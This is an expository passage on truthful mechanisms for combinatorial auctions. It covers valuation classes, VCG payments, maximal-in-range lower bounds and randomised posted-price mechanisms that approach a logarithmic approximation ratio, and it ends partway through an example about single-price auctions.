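# Lower bounds for efficient truthful mechanisms and the logarithmic barrier in combinatorial auctions

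## Auctions of many items, honest bidding and efficient computation

A combinatorial auction sells many items at once and lets each bidder value whole bundles instead of one item at a time. Economists and computer scientists have proposed such auctions for radio spectrum licences, airport landing slots and pollution permits, where one item may be worth much more, or much less, to a bidder who already holds another. A rule for running the auction, called a mechanism, should give the items to the bidders who value them most, make honest bidding the best policy for every bidder, and use a reasonable amount of computation and communication.

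Researchers know how to achieve any two of these goals together, but achieving all three remains an open problem after more than twenty years of work. In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, Qiu (2026) reports that the best deterministic mechanisms that are both truthful and efficient do worse than ordinary algorithms, which assume honest bids, by nearly a factor of √m, where m is the number of items. Yet there is hardly any proof that truthful mechanisms must do this much worse, or, in most settings, that they must do worse at all. Randomised mechanisms do far better. For years the best of them lost a factor of about log m, and there were good reasons to think that this could not be improved, though nobody had proved it. From 2016 onwards, new mechanisms did improve on it. A gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary algorithms may therefore be inherent in the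 problem, or it may only reflect the methods that people have tried so far.

### The auction and its bidders

There are m items and n bidders. Each bidder has a private valuation v, which assigns a value v(S) to every bundle S of items. The empty bundle is worth 0, and adding items never lowers a bundle's value, since the bidder can discard the extra ones. An allocation gives each bidder a bundle, with no item going to two bidders. Its welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive. Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

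The approximation ratio is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare achieved, in the worst case over all valuations the bidders might have. A ratio of 1 is optimal, and a ratio of 2 guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare, which some papers write as 1/2. An upper bound is a ratio that some mechanism achieves. A lower bound, or impossibility result, is a ratio that no mechanism of a stated kind can beat.

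The problem's difficulty depends on the bidders' valuations. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, arranged the main classes of valuations in a hierarchy, each contained in the next, and gave small examples to show that the classes are distinct.

The narrowest relevant class is gross substitutes, in which raising the price of one item never makes the bidder drop another item whose price has not changed. For example, a shopper who would pay 10 for either a blue shirt or a red one, and still only 10 for both, belongs to this class.

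Submodular valuations have diminishing returns, meaning that the value an item adds never rises as the bidder's bundle grows. Suppose a bidder values three items at 2, 2 and 4 but never values any bundle above 4. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, the bidder does best with the first two items, for a profit of 3. If the first price rises to 2, the bidder switches to the third item alone, for a profit of 2. This valuation is submodular but not gross substitutes, because the bidder drops the second item even though its price did not change.

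An XOS valuation uses several price lists, called clauses, and the value of a bundle is the largest total that any clause gives for the items in the bundle. Suppose there are three items, and any one or two of them are worth 2, while all three are worth 3. The second item adds nothing and the third adds 1, so this valuation does not have diminishing returns. Four clauses produce these values: three of them put 2 on a single item and 0 on the rest, and the fourth puts 1 on each item. The fourth clause gives the largest total for the full set, so each item's supporting price, meaning its share of the bundle's value under that clause, is 1.

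A valuation is subadditive as long as two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose any one of three items is worth 2, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. This valuation is subadditive, but no set of clauses can produce it, because a clause that totals 5 over the three items must assign at least 10/3 to some two of them, and a pair is worth only 3.

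General valuations also allow complements. A bidder might value a dinner and a bottle of wine at 10 each but at 40 together. The extreme case is the single-minded bidder, who wants one particular bundle and places no value on any set missing part of it.

Many of the favorable results in this field hold only for gross substitutes valuations. Lehmann and colleagues proved that this class has measure zero when there are three or more items, so a small random change to the values almost always produces a valuation outside the class. Submodular valuations, by contrast, have positive measure.

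### Questions and messages

A valuation over m items consists of 2^m − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty bundle. With 50 items that is more than a thousand trillion numbers, too many to write out, so an algorithm has to work from bidders' answers to questions. The two standard kinds of question are value queries ("What is this bundle worth to you?") and demand queries ("At these item prices, which bundle would you buy?"). The capped bidder above answered two demand queries.

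Demand queries are the more powerful kind, but answering even one can take a lot of computation. Dobzinski (2016) points out in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* that answering one is NP-hard for a bidder whose item values add up until they reach a cap, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

Communication is the most permissive measure of efficiency. Bidders may send any messages they like, everyone sees every message, computation is unlimited, and only the number of bits counts. Values have limited precision, since a single number could otherwise take infinitely many bits. Answers to queries are messages too, so a lower bound on communication applies to every type of query. A lower bound for value queries does not rule out better mechanisms that use demand queries. Some results use a third measure, running time when each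 valuation has a short written description. Under all three measures, "efficient" means that the measured quantity grows at most polynomially in m and n.

### What honesty means

A bidder's profit is the value of the bundle won minus the payment. A mechanism is truthful if answering honestly maximizes each bidder's profit whenever every other bidder acts as some valuation would prescribe. The bidder need not know the others' valuations. Game theorists call this an ex-post Nash equilibrium, and according to *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (2025), it is the usual meaning of "truthful" in this literature. A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if honesty is best whatever the others do, even if their behaviour fits no valuation.

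A mechanism with several rounds can be truthful without being dominant-strategy truthful. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) gives a small example. Two bidders compete for one item, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays the other's bid. If both bid at the same time, honesty is a dominant strategy. Now suppose bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid first, and bids 0.99 if that bid is exactly 1, and 1 otherwise. If bidder 1's value is above 1, bidding 1 and paying 0.99 is better than bidding honestly and paying 1. An honest bidder 2 would not bid this way, whatever their value, so the auction is still truthful, but it is no longer dominant-strategy truthful. The two notions coincide when all bidders report their whole valuations at once, because every possible report is honest for some valuation.

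Randomised mechanisms require a second distinction, which Dobzinski (2010) sets out in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*. A universally truthful mechanism is a random choice among deterministic truthful mechanisms, so a bidder who knew the random outcome in advance would still bid honestly. A mechanism that is truthful in expectation guarantees only that honesty maximises a bidder's average profit. Suppose honesty brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 6 with equal probability, while some lie brings a sure gain of 1. Honesty has the higher average profit, 2 against 1, but a cautious bidder may well lie.

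A mechanism is a better result when it meets a stricter definition of honesty, but an impossibility proof is stronger when it uses a weaker definition, because it then rules out more mechanisms.

### Menus

In a truthful mechanism, once the valuations of all the other bidders are fixed, each bundle has a single price for the remaining bidder, and that price does not depend on the bidder's own valuation. Bundles that the bidder can never win have an infinite price. Dobzinski's *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* gives a short proof. Suppose that a bidder would win the same bundle with valuation v as with valuation v′, but would pay more with v. A bidder whose true valuation is v could then act as if it were v′ and get the same bundle for less, so the mechanism would not be truthful.

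The full list of prices is the bidder's menu. By the same reasoning, a truthful mechanism must always give the bidder a most profitable entry. Otherwise the bidder could get a better one by pretending to have the valuation that wins it. This is the taxation principle, which Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, trace back to at least 1979. The menu may have exponentially many entries and need not appear anywhere in the auction, but the outcomes must agree with it.

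### Payments that make honesty pay

One general method produces truthful mechanisms, and its name, VCG, honours Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The mechanism collects the valuations, finds an allocation with the highest possible welfare, and charges each bidder the loss that their presence causes to the others:

payment = (best welfare the others could reach without this bidder) − (welfare the others get now)

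Subtract this from the bidder's own value and rearrange:

profit = (welfare of the chosen allocation, everyone included) − (best welfare the others could reach without this bidder)

The last term does not depend on anything the bidder does, so the bidder wants the total to be as large as possible. The mechanism is designed to maximize that same total, which requires honest information from the bidder. With a single item, the rule reduces to the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

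With two bidders the menu is easy to write down. The price of a bundle is the rival's value for all the items minus the rival's value for what would be left. Here is a case with two items, a and b:

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bidder 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Bidder 1 faces a price of 4 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 4 for the pair. Its most profitable choice is *b*, which gives a profit of 5. Bidder 2 takes *a*, and the welfare is 9, the highest possible.

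The drawback is that the best allocation can be hard to find. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, count n + 1 runs of an optimiser, one to find the allocation and one per bidder to compute the payments. This is feasible for gross substitutes valuations. A simple procedure starts all prices at zero, raises the price of any item that several bidders demand, and stops when no two bidders want the same item. It gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, and linear programming finds the optimum exactly. Finding the optimum is intractable for submodular bidders. Lehmann and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard even for two bidders whose values are additive up to a cap, and for submodular valuations in general it takes exponential communication.

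### Why an approximate algorithm breaks the payments

An obvious remedy is to keep the VCG payments and accept an approximately optimal allocation. For submodular bidders, a simple candidate is the greedy algorithm of Lehmann and colleagues, which goes through the items in any order and gives each one to the bidder for whom it adds the most value to what they already hold. It needs about mn value queries and has an approximation ratio of 2.

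The proof compares the best total value achievable before and after greedy assigns each item. Suppose greedy gives an item to bidder j, for whom it adds p. If the optimal allocation gave this item to someone else, that bidder loses at most p, since greedy chose the bidder with the highest added value. Bidder j's other items in the optimal allocation may now add less than before, which lowers the total by at most another p. So greedy gains p while the optimum for the remaining items falls by at most 2p. Summed over all items, the optimum is at most twice greedy's total.

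Suppose the mechanism runs greedy on the two bidders in the table, taking a first and then b, and uses greedy to compute VCG payments. If bidder 1 is honest, a adds 5 for bidder 1 and 4 for bidder 2, so bidder 1 gets it. Item b then adds nothing for either bidder. Bidder 2 gets value 0 but would have had 4 without bidder 1, so bidder 1 pays 4 and gains 1. If bidder 1 instead reports a value of 3 for a and the other values honestly, bidder 2 gets a, bidder 1 gets b, the payment is 4 − 4 = 0, and bidder 1 gains 5. In terms of menus, honest bidder 1 gets a at price 4 although b was available at price 0.

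The lie raised the welfare from 5 to 9. VCG payments still tie each bidder's profit to the total welfare, so the only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better allocation, as Nisan and Ronen (2011) observe in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. This can still do harm, because several bidders may try to help at the same time, each guessing what the others will report. Nisan and Ronen give the example of a poor algorithm that awards a single item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. With honest reports, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to report less than Bob, Bob would then want to report less than Alice, and in some natural situations Carol ends up with the item.

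Nor does it help to look for cleverer payments. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two bidders, Red and Green, in which greedy sells the dearest item first. Red values a at 10, b at 6 and the pair at 11. Green is one of two types:

| | a | b | a and b | Greedy gives Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, type 1 | 11 | 10 | 18 | a and b |
| Green, type 2 | 9 | 10 | 19 | b |

By the taxation principle, Red's valuation determines Green's prices for the pair and for b. Type 1 gets the pair and values it 8 more than b alone, so the pair's price can exceed b's by at most 8. Type 2 gets only b but values the pair 9 more, so the pair's price must exceed b's by at least 9. No payments satisfy both conditions, because the allocation gives the extra item to the type that values it less.

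Nisan and Ronen proved that a mechanism with VCG payments is truthful, up to technicalities about ties, only if its algorithm optimises exactly over some fixed set of allocations (a maximal-in-range mechanism). Most natural approximation algorithms do not do this.

### Two constraints at once

For submodular bidders, a mechanism that only has to be truthful, or only has to be efficient, can achieve a small constant ratio. With unlimited computation and communication, VCG is truthful and has ratio 1. If bidders are assumed to be honest, greedy has ratio 2, and Vondrák's later algorithm improves this to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, also using only value queries. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan asked in 2001 whether a mechanism that is both truthful and efficient could achieve any constant ratio for these bidders.

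A lower bound for truthful mechanisms that exceeds the ratio ordinary algorithms achieve has to use both truthfulness and the limit on communication (or on queries, or on running time) in the same argument. Suppose someone offered a proof that no efficient truthful mechanism for submodular bidders has a ratio below 3. If the proof used only the limit on communication, it would also apply to the greedy algorithm with honest bidders, which has ratio 2, so it would have to contain a mistake. If it used only truthfulness, it would also apply to VCG, which is truthful and has ratio 1, so it would again be wrong.

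## The gap for deterministic mechanisms and the mechanisms that set it

The gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary algorithms depends on the bidders' valuations. For gross substitutes there is no gap, because VCG runs efficiently. For every wider class, Qiu and Weinberg's mechanisms have the best known ratios among deterministic truthful mechanisms, according to both *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2026) and Qiu (October 2026).

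The table compares ratios under polynomial communication. Where a ratio grows with the number of items m, the table omits constant factors.

| Valuations | Ordinary algorithms | Deterministic truthful mechanisms | Lower bound for deterministic truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | just under 1.58 | √(m/log m) | 2e/(2e − 1), about 1.23 |
| XOS | e/(e − 1), about 1.58 | √(m/log m) | about 1.58 |
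| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | 2 |
| General | √m | m/log m | √m |

The last column repeats the limits on ordinary algorithms. These apply to truthful mechanisms automatically, because a truthful mechanism is also an algorithm.

The table describes auctions with many bidders. With n bidders, a seller can always sell all the items as a single lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. This mechanism is truthful. Its ratio is at most n because the optimum is a sum of n values, none of which exceeds the winner's value for the whole lot. With two bidders, the ratio is therefore at most 2, whatever their valuations.

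### A mechanism with a short list of allocations

A simple mechanism for subadditive bidders, from Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira's *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions with Complement-Free Bidders*, shows where the square root comes from. It either gives every item to one bidder or gives each bidder at most one item. The mechanism queries each bidder for the value of the full set and of each individual item, which takes m + 1 value queries per bidder. It then finds the best allocation of at most one item each, a matching problem that standard algorithms solve quickly, and compares its total value with the highest value any bidder puts on the full set. It chooses whichever allocation has the larger value. Bidders make VCG payments calculated over only these two types of allocation.

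This is a maximal-in-range mechanism, and the permitted allocations are its range. Bidders do best by reporting their true values because the algorithm, unlike a greedy one, always finds the best allocation in its range, and no false report can produce an allocation outside it.

The ratio is at most 2√m. For example, if m = 10,000, then √m = 100. In an optimal allocation, either the bidders who get more than 100 items or those who get at most 100 must account for at least half of the welfare.

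Suppose the bidders with large bundles, of more than 100 items each, hold at least half of the optimal welfare. There are 10,000 items, so there are fewer than 100 such bidders. One of them must therefore hold at least 1/100 of the group's welfare, which is at least 1/200 of the optimum. Giving this bidder all the items achieves at least that much welfare.

Now suppose the bidders with small bundles account for half of the optimum. Each holds at most 100 items, and a subadditive bidder values a bundle at no more than the sum of its items' separate values, so some item is worth at least 1/100 of the bundle. Giving each bidder that one item is possible because the bundles do not overlap, and the total value is again at least 1/200 of the optimum.

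The mechanism thus guarantees a ratio of 200, where an ordinary algorithm guarantees 2. If the best allocation is worth $10 million, the mechanism guarantees $50,000 and the algorithm $5 million. Large losses can actually occur. Suppose 100 bidders each want their own 100 items, at $1 per item. The best allocation is worth $10,000, but selling everything to one bidder yields $100, and so does selling one item to each. The ratio is 100, which is exactly √m.

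### Larger ranges

The argument for small bundles fails when items are complements. A single-minded bidder who wants 50 items may place no value on any one of them alone, so handing out single items can yield no value.

For general valuations, an older mechanism divides the items into k fixed chunks and finds the best way to allocate whole chunks. A bidder can receive only 2^k different bundles, which is polynomial in m if k is about log m. The approximation ratio is m/√k. The mechanism's weakness is that it can never give two items in the same chunk to different bidders. Qiu and Weinberg divide the items at random many times and let the mechanism use any one of the partitions. For any small set of items, at least one partition is likely to put each item in a different chunk. A single random partition into 10 chunks separates a given set of 10 items with probability 10!/10^10, about 1 in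 2,800. When the size of the set is proportional to log m, the probability is one over a polynomial in m, so polynomially many partitions are enough.

The proof of the ratio again divides the bidders by the size of their bundles in the optimum. At most m/(2k) bidders hold more than 2k items, so giving everything to the best of them recovers at least 2k/m of their combined value in the optimum. The other bidders fit into at most m/(2k) groups, each holding at most 4k items. One partition puts the items of the best group in separate chunks, so the mechanism can give that group everything it held in the optimum, which is worth at least 2k/m of the groups' combined value there. One of the two options is worth at least k/m of the optimum, so the ratio is m/k. With polynomial communication, this gives the m/log m in the table.

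For subadditive bidders, Qiu and Weinberg first divide the items into about √(m/k) buckets, then assign each bidder to one bucket and run the chunk mechanism inside each bucket. With 10,000 items and k = 13, this makes roughly 28 buckets of 360 items, each with 13 chunks of 28. As before, a few bidders may hold very large bundles in the optimum, and the mechanism can give all the items to one of them. It divides the remaining bidders into about 28 groups and matches the groups with the buckets. Rotating this matching 28 times pairs each group with every bucket once. By subadditivity, the values over all 28 rotations add up to at least the optimum for these bidders, so the best rotation achieves at least 1/28 of it. This ratio of √(m/k) improves on the simple mechanism by a factor of √log m, which is 3 or 4 at 10,000 items, ignoring constants.

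A range can also exploit special structure in the auction. Christodoulou and colleagues study auctions in which each item is of use to only two bidders. Such an auction can be drawn as a graph, with bidders as points and each item as a line between the two bidders who can use it. If the points are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, the mechanism can pick any colour and give every bidder of that colour all the items they can use without conflict. With c colours the range has only c allocations, and the best of them has a ratio of at most c even for general valuations, because each colour's allocation gives its bidders at least as much value as they get in the optimum. If the graph is a tree, finding an exact optimum takes only polynomial communication, so VCG itself can be used.

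### Limits on the whole family

Dobzinski and Nisan (2006), in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, introduced a way to prove lower bounds for maximal-in-range mechanisms that hold for every choice of range. Their example is an auction of m identical items with two bidders. Suppose the range lacks the split that gives q items to the first bidder and m − q to the second. Let the first bidder value q or more items at 1 and fewer at 0, and let the second do the same with m − q. The missing split is worth 2 and every other allocation is worth at most 1, so the ratio is at least 2. If no split is missing, the mechanism has to find the true optimum, which takes communication exponential in log m. Every efficient maximal-in-range mechanism for this auction therefore has a ratio of at least 2, although efficient algorithms that need not be truthful can get arbitrarily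 close to 1.

The argument for submodular bidders in a combinatorial auction has the same two parts. The first shows that a good range must be large. Take 10,000 items and 10 bidders, and for each item pick one bidder at random who values it at 1, while the others value it at 0. The optimum is worth 10,000, but an allocation fixed in advance gets only about 1,000, and the chance that it gets more than 2,000 is less than 1 in 10^144. If the range has fewer than 10^144 allocations, then for some choice of valuations all of them are worth 2,000 or less, and the ratio is at least 5. However, the range might include every way of giving some of the m items to bidder 1 and nothing to anyone else, which adds 2^m allocations, none of them better than giving bidder 1 everything. Dobzinski and Nisan therefore count the fewest allocations needed to cover the range, where one allocation covers another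 if each bidder's bundle in the first contains their bundle in the second.

The second part shows that optimising over a large range requires a lot of communication. A range that is large in this sense contains a long list of allocations in which, for some pair of bidders, the first bidder's bundle in any allocation overlaps the second bidder's bundle in every other allocation. Suppose each of the two privately marks some allocations on the list, and their valuations give full value only for a bundle from a marked allocation. Both can get full value only if they have marked an allocation in common. Deciding whether they have is the set disjointness problem, a standard hard problem in communication complexity, which takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the list. The valuations can still be submodular. Each item adds 1 until the bundle is one item short of full size, and the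 last item adds a full 1 only if the bundle comes from a marked allocation.

A maximal-in-range mechanism for submodular bidders needs exponential communication to beat a ratio of about m^(1/6), as long as there are enough bidders. Later work raised this bound to nearly m^(1/3) by finding a group of bidders and a set of items such that the range includes every way of dividing those items among those bidders. This method cannot raise the bound much further, because some ranges that give good approximations contain no larger set of this kind.

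Qiu and Weinberg reached the square root by requiring less of the range. They look for a large set of items in which each item has its own pair of possible recipients, and the range contains every combination of choices. As in the graph auctions, one can draw the bidders as points and each item as a line between its two possible recipients. Suppose two of these allocations are picked at random, and some bidders take their bundles from one while the rest take theirs from the other. Each item whose line joins the two groups has a one in four chance of going to both of its possible recipients. With 40 such items, the chance of avoiding every conflict is about 1 in 100,000. A long list of random allocations is therefore very likely to have no feasible mixture, and the bidders again face a disjointness problem. Making this work for submodular bidders takes much more care, since each bidder's bundles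 must all have the same size.

The result is a lower bound of √m/log m on the approximation ratio with polynomial communication, within a factor of about √log m of the best mechanism. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponents 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 give ratios of about 5, 22 and 100 for 10,000 items.

For general valuations, the two bounds match up to a constant factor. Qiu and Weinberg consider 2m/k single-minded bidders who want disjoint bundles of k/2 items each. The optimum satisfies all of them, so a mechanism with a ratio of m/k must satisfy at least two for every way of dividing the items into bundles. A counting argument shows that, for some pair of bidders and some set of items whose size is proportional to k, the range includes every division of those items between the two. Finding the best division takes communication exponential in k.

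This also determines how much extra communication can help. For general valuations, a maximal-in-range mechanism would need k to be about √m to reach a ratio of √m, which non-truthful algorithms achieve with little communication. With 10,000 items, that means roughly 2^100 bits, or 10^30, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Truthful mechanisms outside the family

These lower bounds rely on the mechanism finding the exact best allocation in its range, because that requirement makes the communication problem hard. They also cover affine maximisers, a slightly larger family that gives each bidder's value a fixed weight and adds fixed bonuses to certain allocations. Scaling up all the values makes the bonuses irrelevant, and rescaling each bidder's values cancels the weights, so an affine maximiser can simulate a maximal-in-range mechanism with the same range.

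Other truthful mechanisms do not optimise over their range. In a fixed-price auction, bidders arrive in turn and buy what they like at posted prices that they cannot influence. Suppose a single item costs $5, the first bidder values it at $6, and the second values it at $100. The first bidder buys it, although the second values it more. If the first bidder had valued it at $4, the second would have bought it, so both allocations are in the range and the auction chose the worse one. The auction is truthful and needs almost no communication, but it is not maximal-in-range, so the lower bounds for maximal-in-range mechanisms do not apply to it. This example is a poor auction, but randomised fixed-price auctions with better prices achieve ratios far below √m for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders.

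Nobody has yet used this freedom to design a deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication that beats the best known maximal-in-range mechanism for these classes, and some researchers conjecture that no such mechanism exists.

If bidders answer only value queries, however, even algorithms that need not be truthful cannot beat a ratio of m/log m for general valuations, or √(m/log m) for XOS and subadditive ones. Maximal-in-range mechanisms match these limits, so requiring truthfulness worsens the ratio by at most a constant factor in these cases. For submodular bidders there is a proven gap, since the greedy algorithm achieves a ratio of 2 with value queries and no deterministic truthful mechanism can beat about √(m/log m).

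Ron and colleagues point out that with unrestricted communication, every known lower bound on truthful mechanisms for submodular, XOS, subadditive and general valuations also holds for ordinary algorithms. None of these bounds therefore proves a gap between the two. One example is the bound of 2 for subadditive bidders. Its proof starts with bidders who value every bundle at either 0 or 1, chosen so that it takes exponential communication to tell whether all n bidders can get a bundle worth 1 or only one of them can. Adding 1 to the value of every non-empty bundle makes all these values 1 or 2, so the valuations are subadditive. The optimum is then 2n if all the bidders can be satisfied and n + 1 otherwise, so no efficient algorithm, truthful or not, can beat a ratio of 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.98 for 100 bidders.

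Researchers have proved a gap between deterministic truthful mechanisms and ordinary algorithms only in narrower or artificial settings, such as auctions with exactly two XOS bidders or auctions that mix subadditive and single-minded bidders. In both settings the proven gap is a constant factor.

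## Why a logarithmic ratio looked like the right answer

Randomised mechanisms come much closer to the approximation ratios of ordinary algorithms than deterministic ones do. *Truthful Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, 2005) gives two universally truthful mechanisms. One has a ratio of √m for general valuations, which matches ordinary algorithms up to a constant factor. The other has a ratio of log² m for XOS bidders, a class that includes all submodular bidders. The best earlier truthful mechanism for submodular bidders had a ratio of √m.

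Dobzinski lowered the ratio to log m · log log m in 2007 with a mechanism that also handles subadditive bidders. In 2012 Piotr Krysta and Berthold Vöcking reached log m for XOS bidders. Fotakis, Lotidis and Podimata set out this sequence in *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions* (2018). With a million items, √m is 1,000. Ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, the later ratios of log² m, log m · log log m and log m are about 400, 86 and 20.

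### Good prices are enough

These mechanisms all build on the fixed-price auction, in which bidders arrive in turn and buy their favourite remaining bundle at posted prices. Each bidder answers a single demand query. A bidder cannot gain by lying, because an honest answer already gets them the most profitable bundle available and a false one doesn't change the prices. This is true whatever the other bidders do, so the auction is dominant-strategy truthful. It is universally truthful if the seller draws the prices at random beforehand.

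The welfare depends on the prices. Take an optimal allocation among XOS bidders, and call the bidder who gets an item in that allocation the item's owner. An item's supporting price is the amount it contributes to the value of its owner's bundle. Suppose the seller charges half the supporting price for each item, so an item with a supporting price of $10 sells for $5. Either another bidder buys that item before the owner arrives and pays $5, or the item is still there and the owner can gain $5 by buying it. The owner could buy every item of the optimal bundle that is still available, for a profit of at least half the sum of their supporting prices, because an XOS bidder values part of a bundle at no less than the sum of the supporting prices of the items in it. The owner will buy something else only if it is at least as profitable.

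Welfare equals the payments plus the bidders' profits. If every price is half the supporting price, each item adds half its supporting price to either the payments or the profits, so the auction achieves at least half of the optimum for any order of arrival. The greedy algorithm also has a ratio of 2, but only with honest bidders.

Assadi and Singla (2019), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, prove a general version of the lemma that allows for inaccurate prices. If some items have prices between a fraction δ and one half of their supporting prices, the welfare is at least δ times the total of those items' supporting prices, however badly the seller prices the rest. A price of $1 on the $10 item therefore guarantees at least $1 of welfare. At $12 the item may not sell, and at one cent it may go to someone who values it at two cents.

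The seller needs good prices, but the supporting prices depend on the bidders' private valuations. A bidder whose answers affect their own prices has a reason to lie. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* shows that a seller who knows the probability distributions behind the valuations can work out suitable prices in advance. Without that knowledge, the seller has to guess prices or learn them from bidders to whom those prices will not apply.

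### Guessing one price for everything

Let V be the highest value that any bidder places on the full set of items, and suppose for now that the seller knows V. No supporting price exceeds V. There are only m items, so the items with supporting prices below V/(2m) have a total price of less than V/2, which is at most half of the optimum. The seller can ignore these items, and the remaining supporting prices still add up to at least half of the optimum.

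With 10,000 items, the remaining supporting prices lie between V/20,000 and V. Fifteen bins cover this range if the top of each bin is twice its bottom. The seller picks a bin at random and charges half of its lowest price for every item. Each item in the chosen bin is then priced at between a quarter and a half of its supporting price, so by the lemma the welfare is at least a quarter of that bin's total. Each bin has a 1 in 15 chance of being picked, so the average welfare is at least 1/60 of the total over all bins, or 1/120 of the optimum.

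The number of bins grows in proportion to log m, and so does the ratio. A million items need 21 bins, which gives a ratio of 168. The simple deterministic mechanism that sells either everything to one bidder or one item to each bidder guarantees a worse ratio of 2,000. In a 2020 summary of their work, Assadi and Singla present the random single price as a very simple way to get a logarithmic ratio when the seller knows the range of prices in advance.

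The 2006 mechanism for general valuations, described in *Randomized Mechanism Design* (Vöcking, 2012), shows how a seller can learn about the range without giving anyone a reason to lie. It randomly assigns most bidders to a first group and a few to a second and a third. The third group never receives anything, so its members gain nothing by lying, and the mechanism uses their answers to estimate the optimum. The first group then bids for all the items as a single lot in a second-price auction, with a minimum price equal to the estimate divided by √m. If nobody meets the minimum, the second group buys at one fixed price per item, proportional to the estimate divided by m.

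If some bidder values the full set at 1/√m of the optimum or more, that bidder is probably in the first group, and selling all the items together is good enough. Otherwise, no single bidder contributes much to the optimum, so a random group is a fair sample and the estimate is accurate to within a constant factor.

A single price also works for subadditive bidders, who may have no supporting prices. Balcan, Blum and Mansour argue this from demand curves in *Item Pricing for Revenue Maximization*. The seller offers each bidder only their bundle from the optimum, at the same price for every item, and raises the price slowly from zero. The bidder's profit starts at the full value of the bundle and falls to zero, at a rate equal to the number of items they still want. The area under the demand curve therefore equals the bundle's value, and the areas for all bidders add up to the optimum.

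If the price doubles at each step, most of this area is divided among about log m rectangles, so a random one contains about 1/log m of the optimum on average. If a bidder wants a set of items at that rectangle's price p, every subset of it is worth at least p per item to the bidder, because otherwise, by subadditivity, the bidder would do better without that subset. The argument about owners and earlier buyers then applies to an auction with price p/2.

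### Prices that rise with each sale

Krysta and Vöcking found a way to avoid guessing a price. Their mechanism starts every item at the same low price, L/4m, where L is no larger than the optimum and at most one bidder values the full set of items above L. Standard techniques can find such an L. Bidders arrive one at a time and choose their favourite bundles, and each item a bidder chooses doubles in price for later bidders.

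We first assume that the seller has as many copies of each item as needed. With 10,000 items, the price of an item passes L after 16 sales. Only the one bidder with a value above L could still want it, so the seller sells at most 17 copies.

Let P be the sum of all the final prices. Since the prices double, the payments for an item add up to its final price minus its starting price. The total payments are therefore P − L/4, and the welfare is at least that much. Each bidder could also have bought their optimal bundle for no more than its final price, so the welfare is at least the optimum minus P. Adding the two bounds cancels P:

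2 × welfare ≥ optimum − L/4 ≥ ¾ × optimum

The seller thus achieves at least 3/8 of the optimum, but may sell up to 17 copies of each item when only one exists.

To get back to one copy of each item, the mechanism gives each bidder their chosen bundle with probability 1/34 and nothing otherwise. The prices rise either way. For any item, at most 17 earlier bidders have had a 1/34 chance of taking it, so it is still available with probability at least one half. An XOS bidder's expected value for the available part of their optimal bundle is therefore at least half their value for the whole bundle.

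The bundles that bidders choose are now worth at least 1/8 of the optimum on average, and each bidder receives theirs with probability 1/34, which gives a ratio of 272. For m items, the ratio is about 16 log m. The constant is worse than for the random single price, but the mechanism works without guessing which prices matter. It is universally truthful because a bidder's prices depend only on earlier bidders, and the coin flip is independent of everyone's answers.

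Requiring truthfulness only in expectation improved the ratio only slightly. *Truthfulness via Proxies* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) describes such a mechanism for subadditive bidders, with a ratio of log m/log log m. This improves on log m by a factor of log log m, which is a little over 4 for a million items.

### One price cannot beat the logarithm

Before Dobzinski beat it in 2016, log m could look like the best possible ratio for three reasons. Each concerns only one way of designing or analysing a mechanism, so none gives a lower bound, which would have to cover every efficient truthful mechanism.

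One reason is that an auction with the same price for every item cannot do better than log m. Suppose 8 items are worth $1 each to their owners, 4 are worth $2, 2 are worth $4 and one is worth $8. Each group is worth $8 in total, so the optimum is $32. There are also three rivals:

- The $1 rival values every item worth more than $1 to its owner at exactly $1.
- The $2 rival values every item worth more than $2 to its owner at exactly $2.
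- The $4 rival values the $8 item at $4.

The rivals arrive before the owners, in this order.

| Price of every item | Rivals get | Owners get | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under $1 | 7 items at $1 each | 8 items at $1 each | $15 |
| Just under $2 | 3 items at $2 each | 4 items at $2 each | $14 |
| Just under $4 | 1 item at $4 | 2 items at $4 each | $12 |
| Just under $8 | nothing | 1 item at $8 | $8 |

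At a low price, the $1 rival takes all the better items before their owners arrive. A higher price keeps that rival out, but the next rival takes the items above it, and the cheaper items go unsold. A price between two in the table gives the same result as the higher one.

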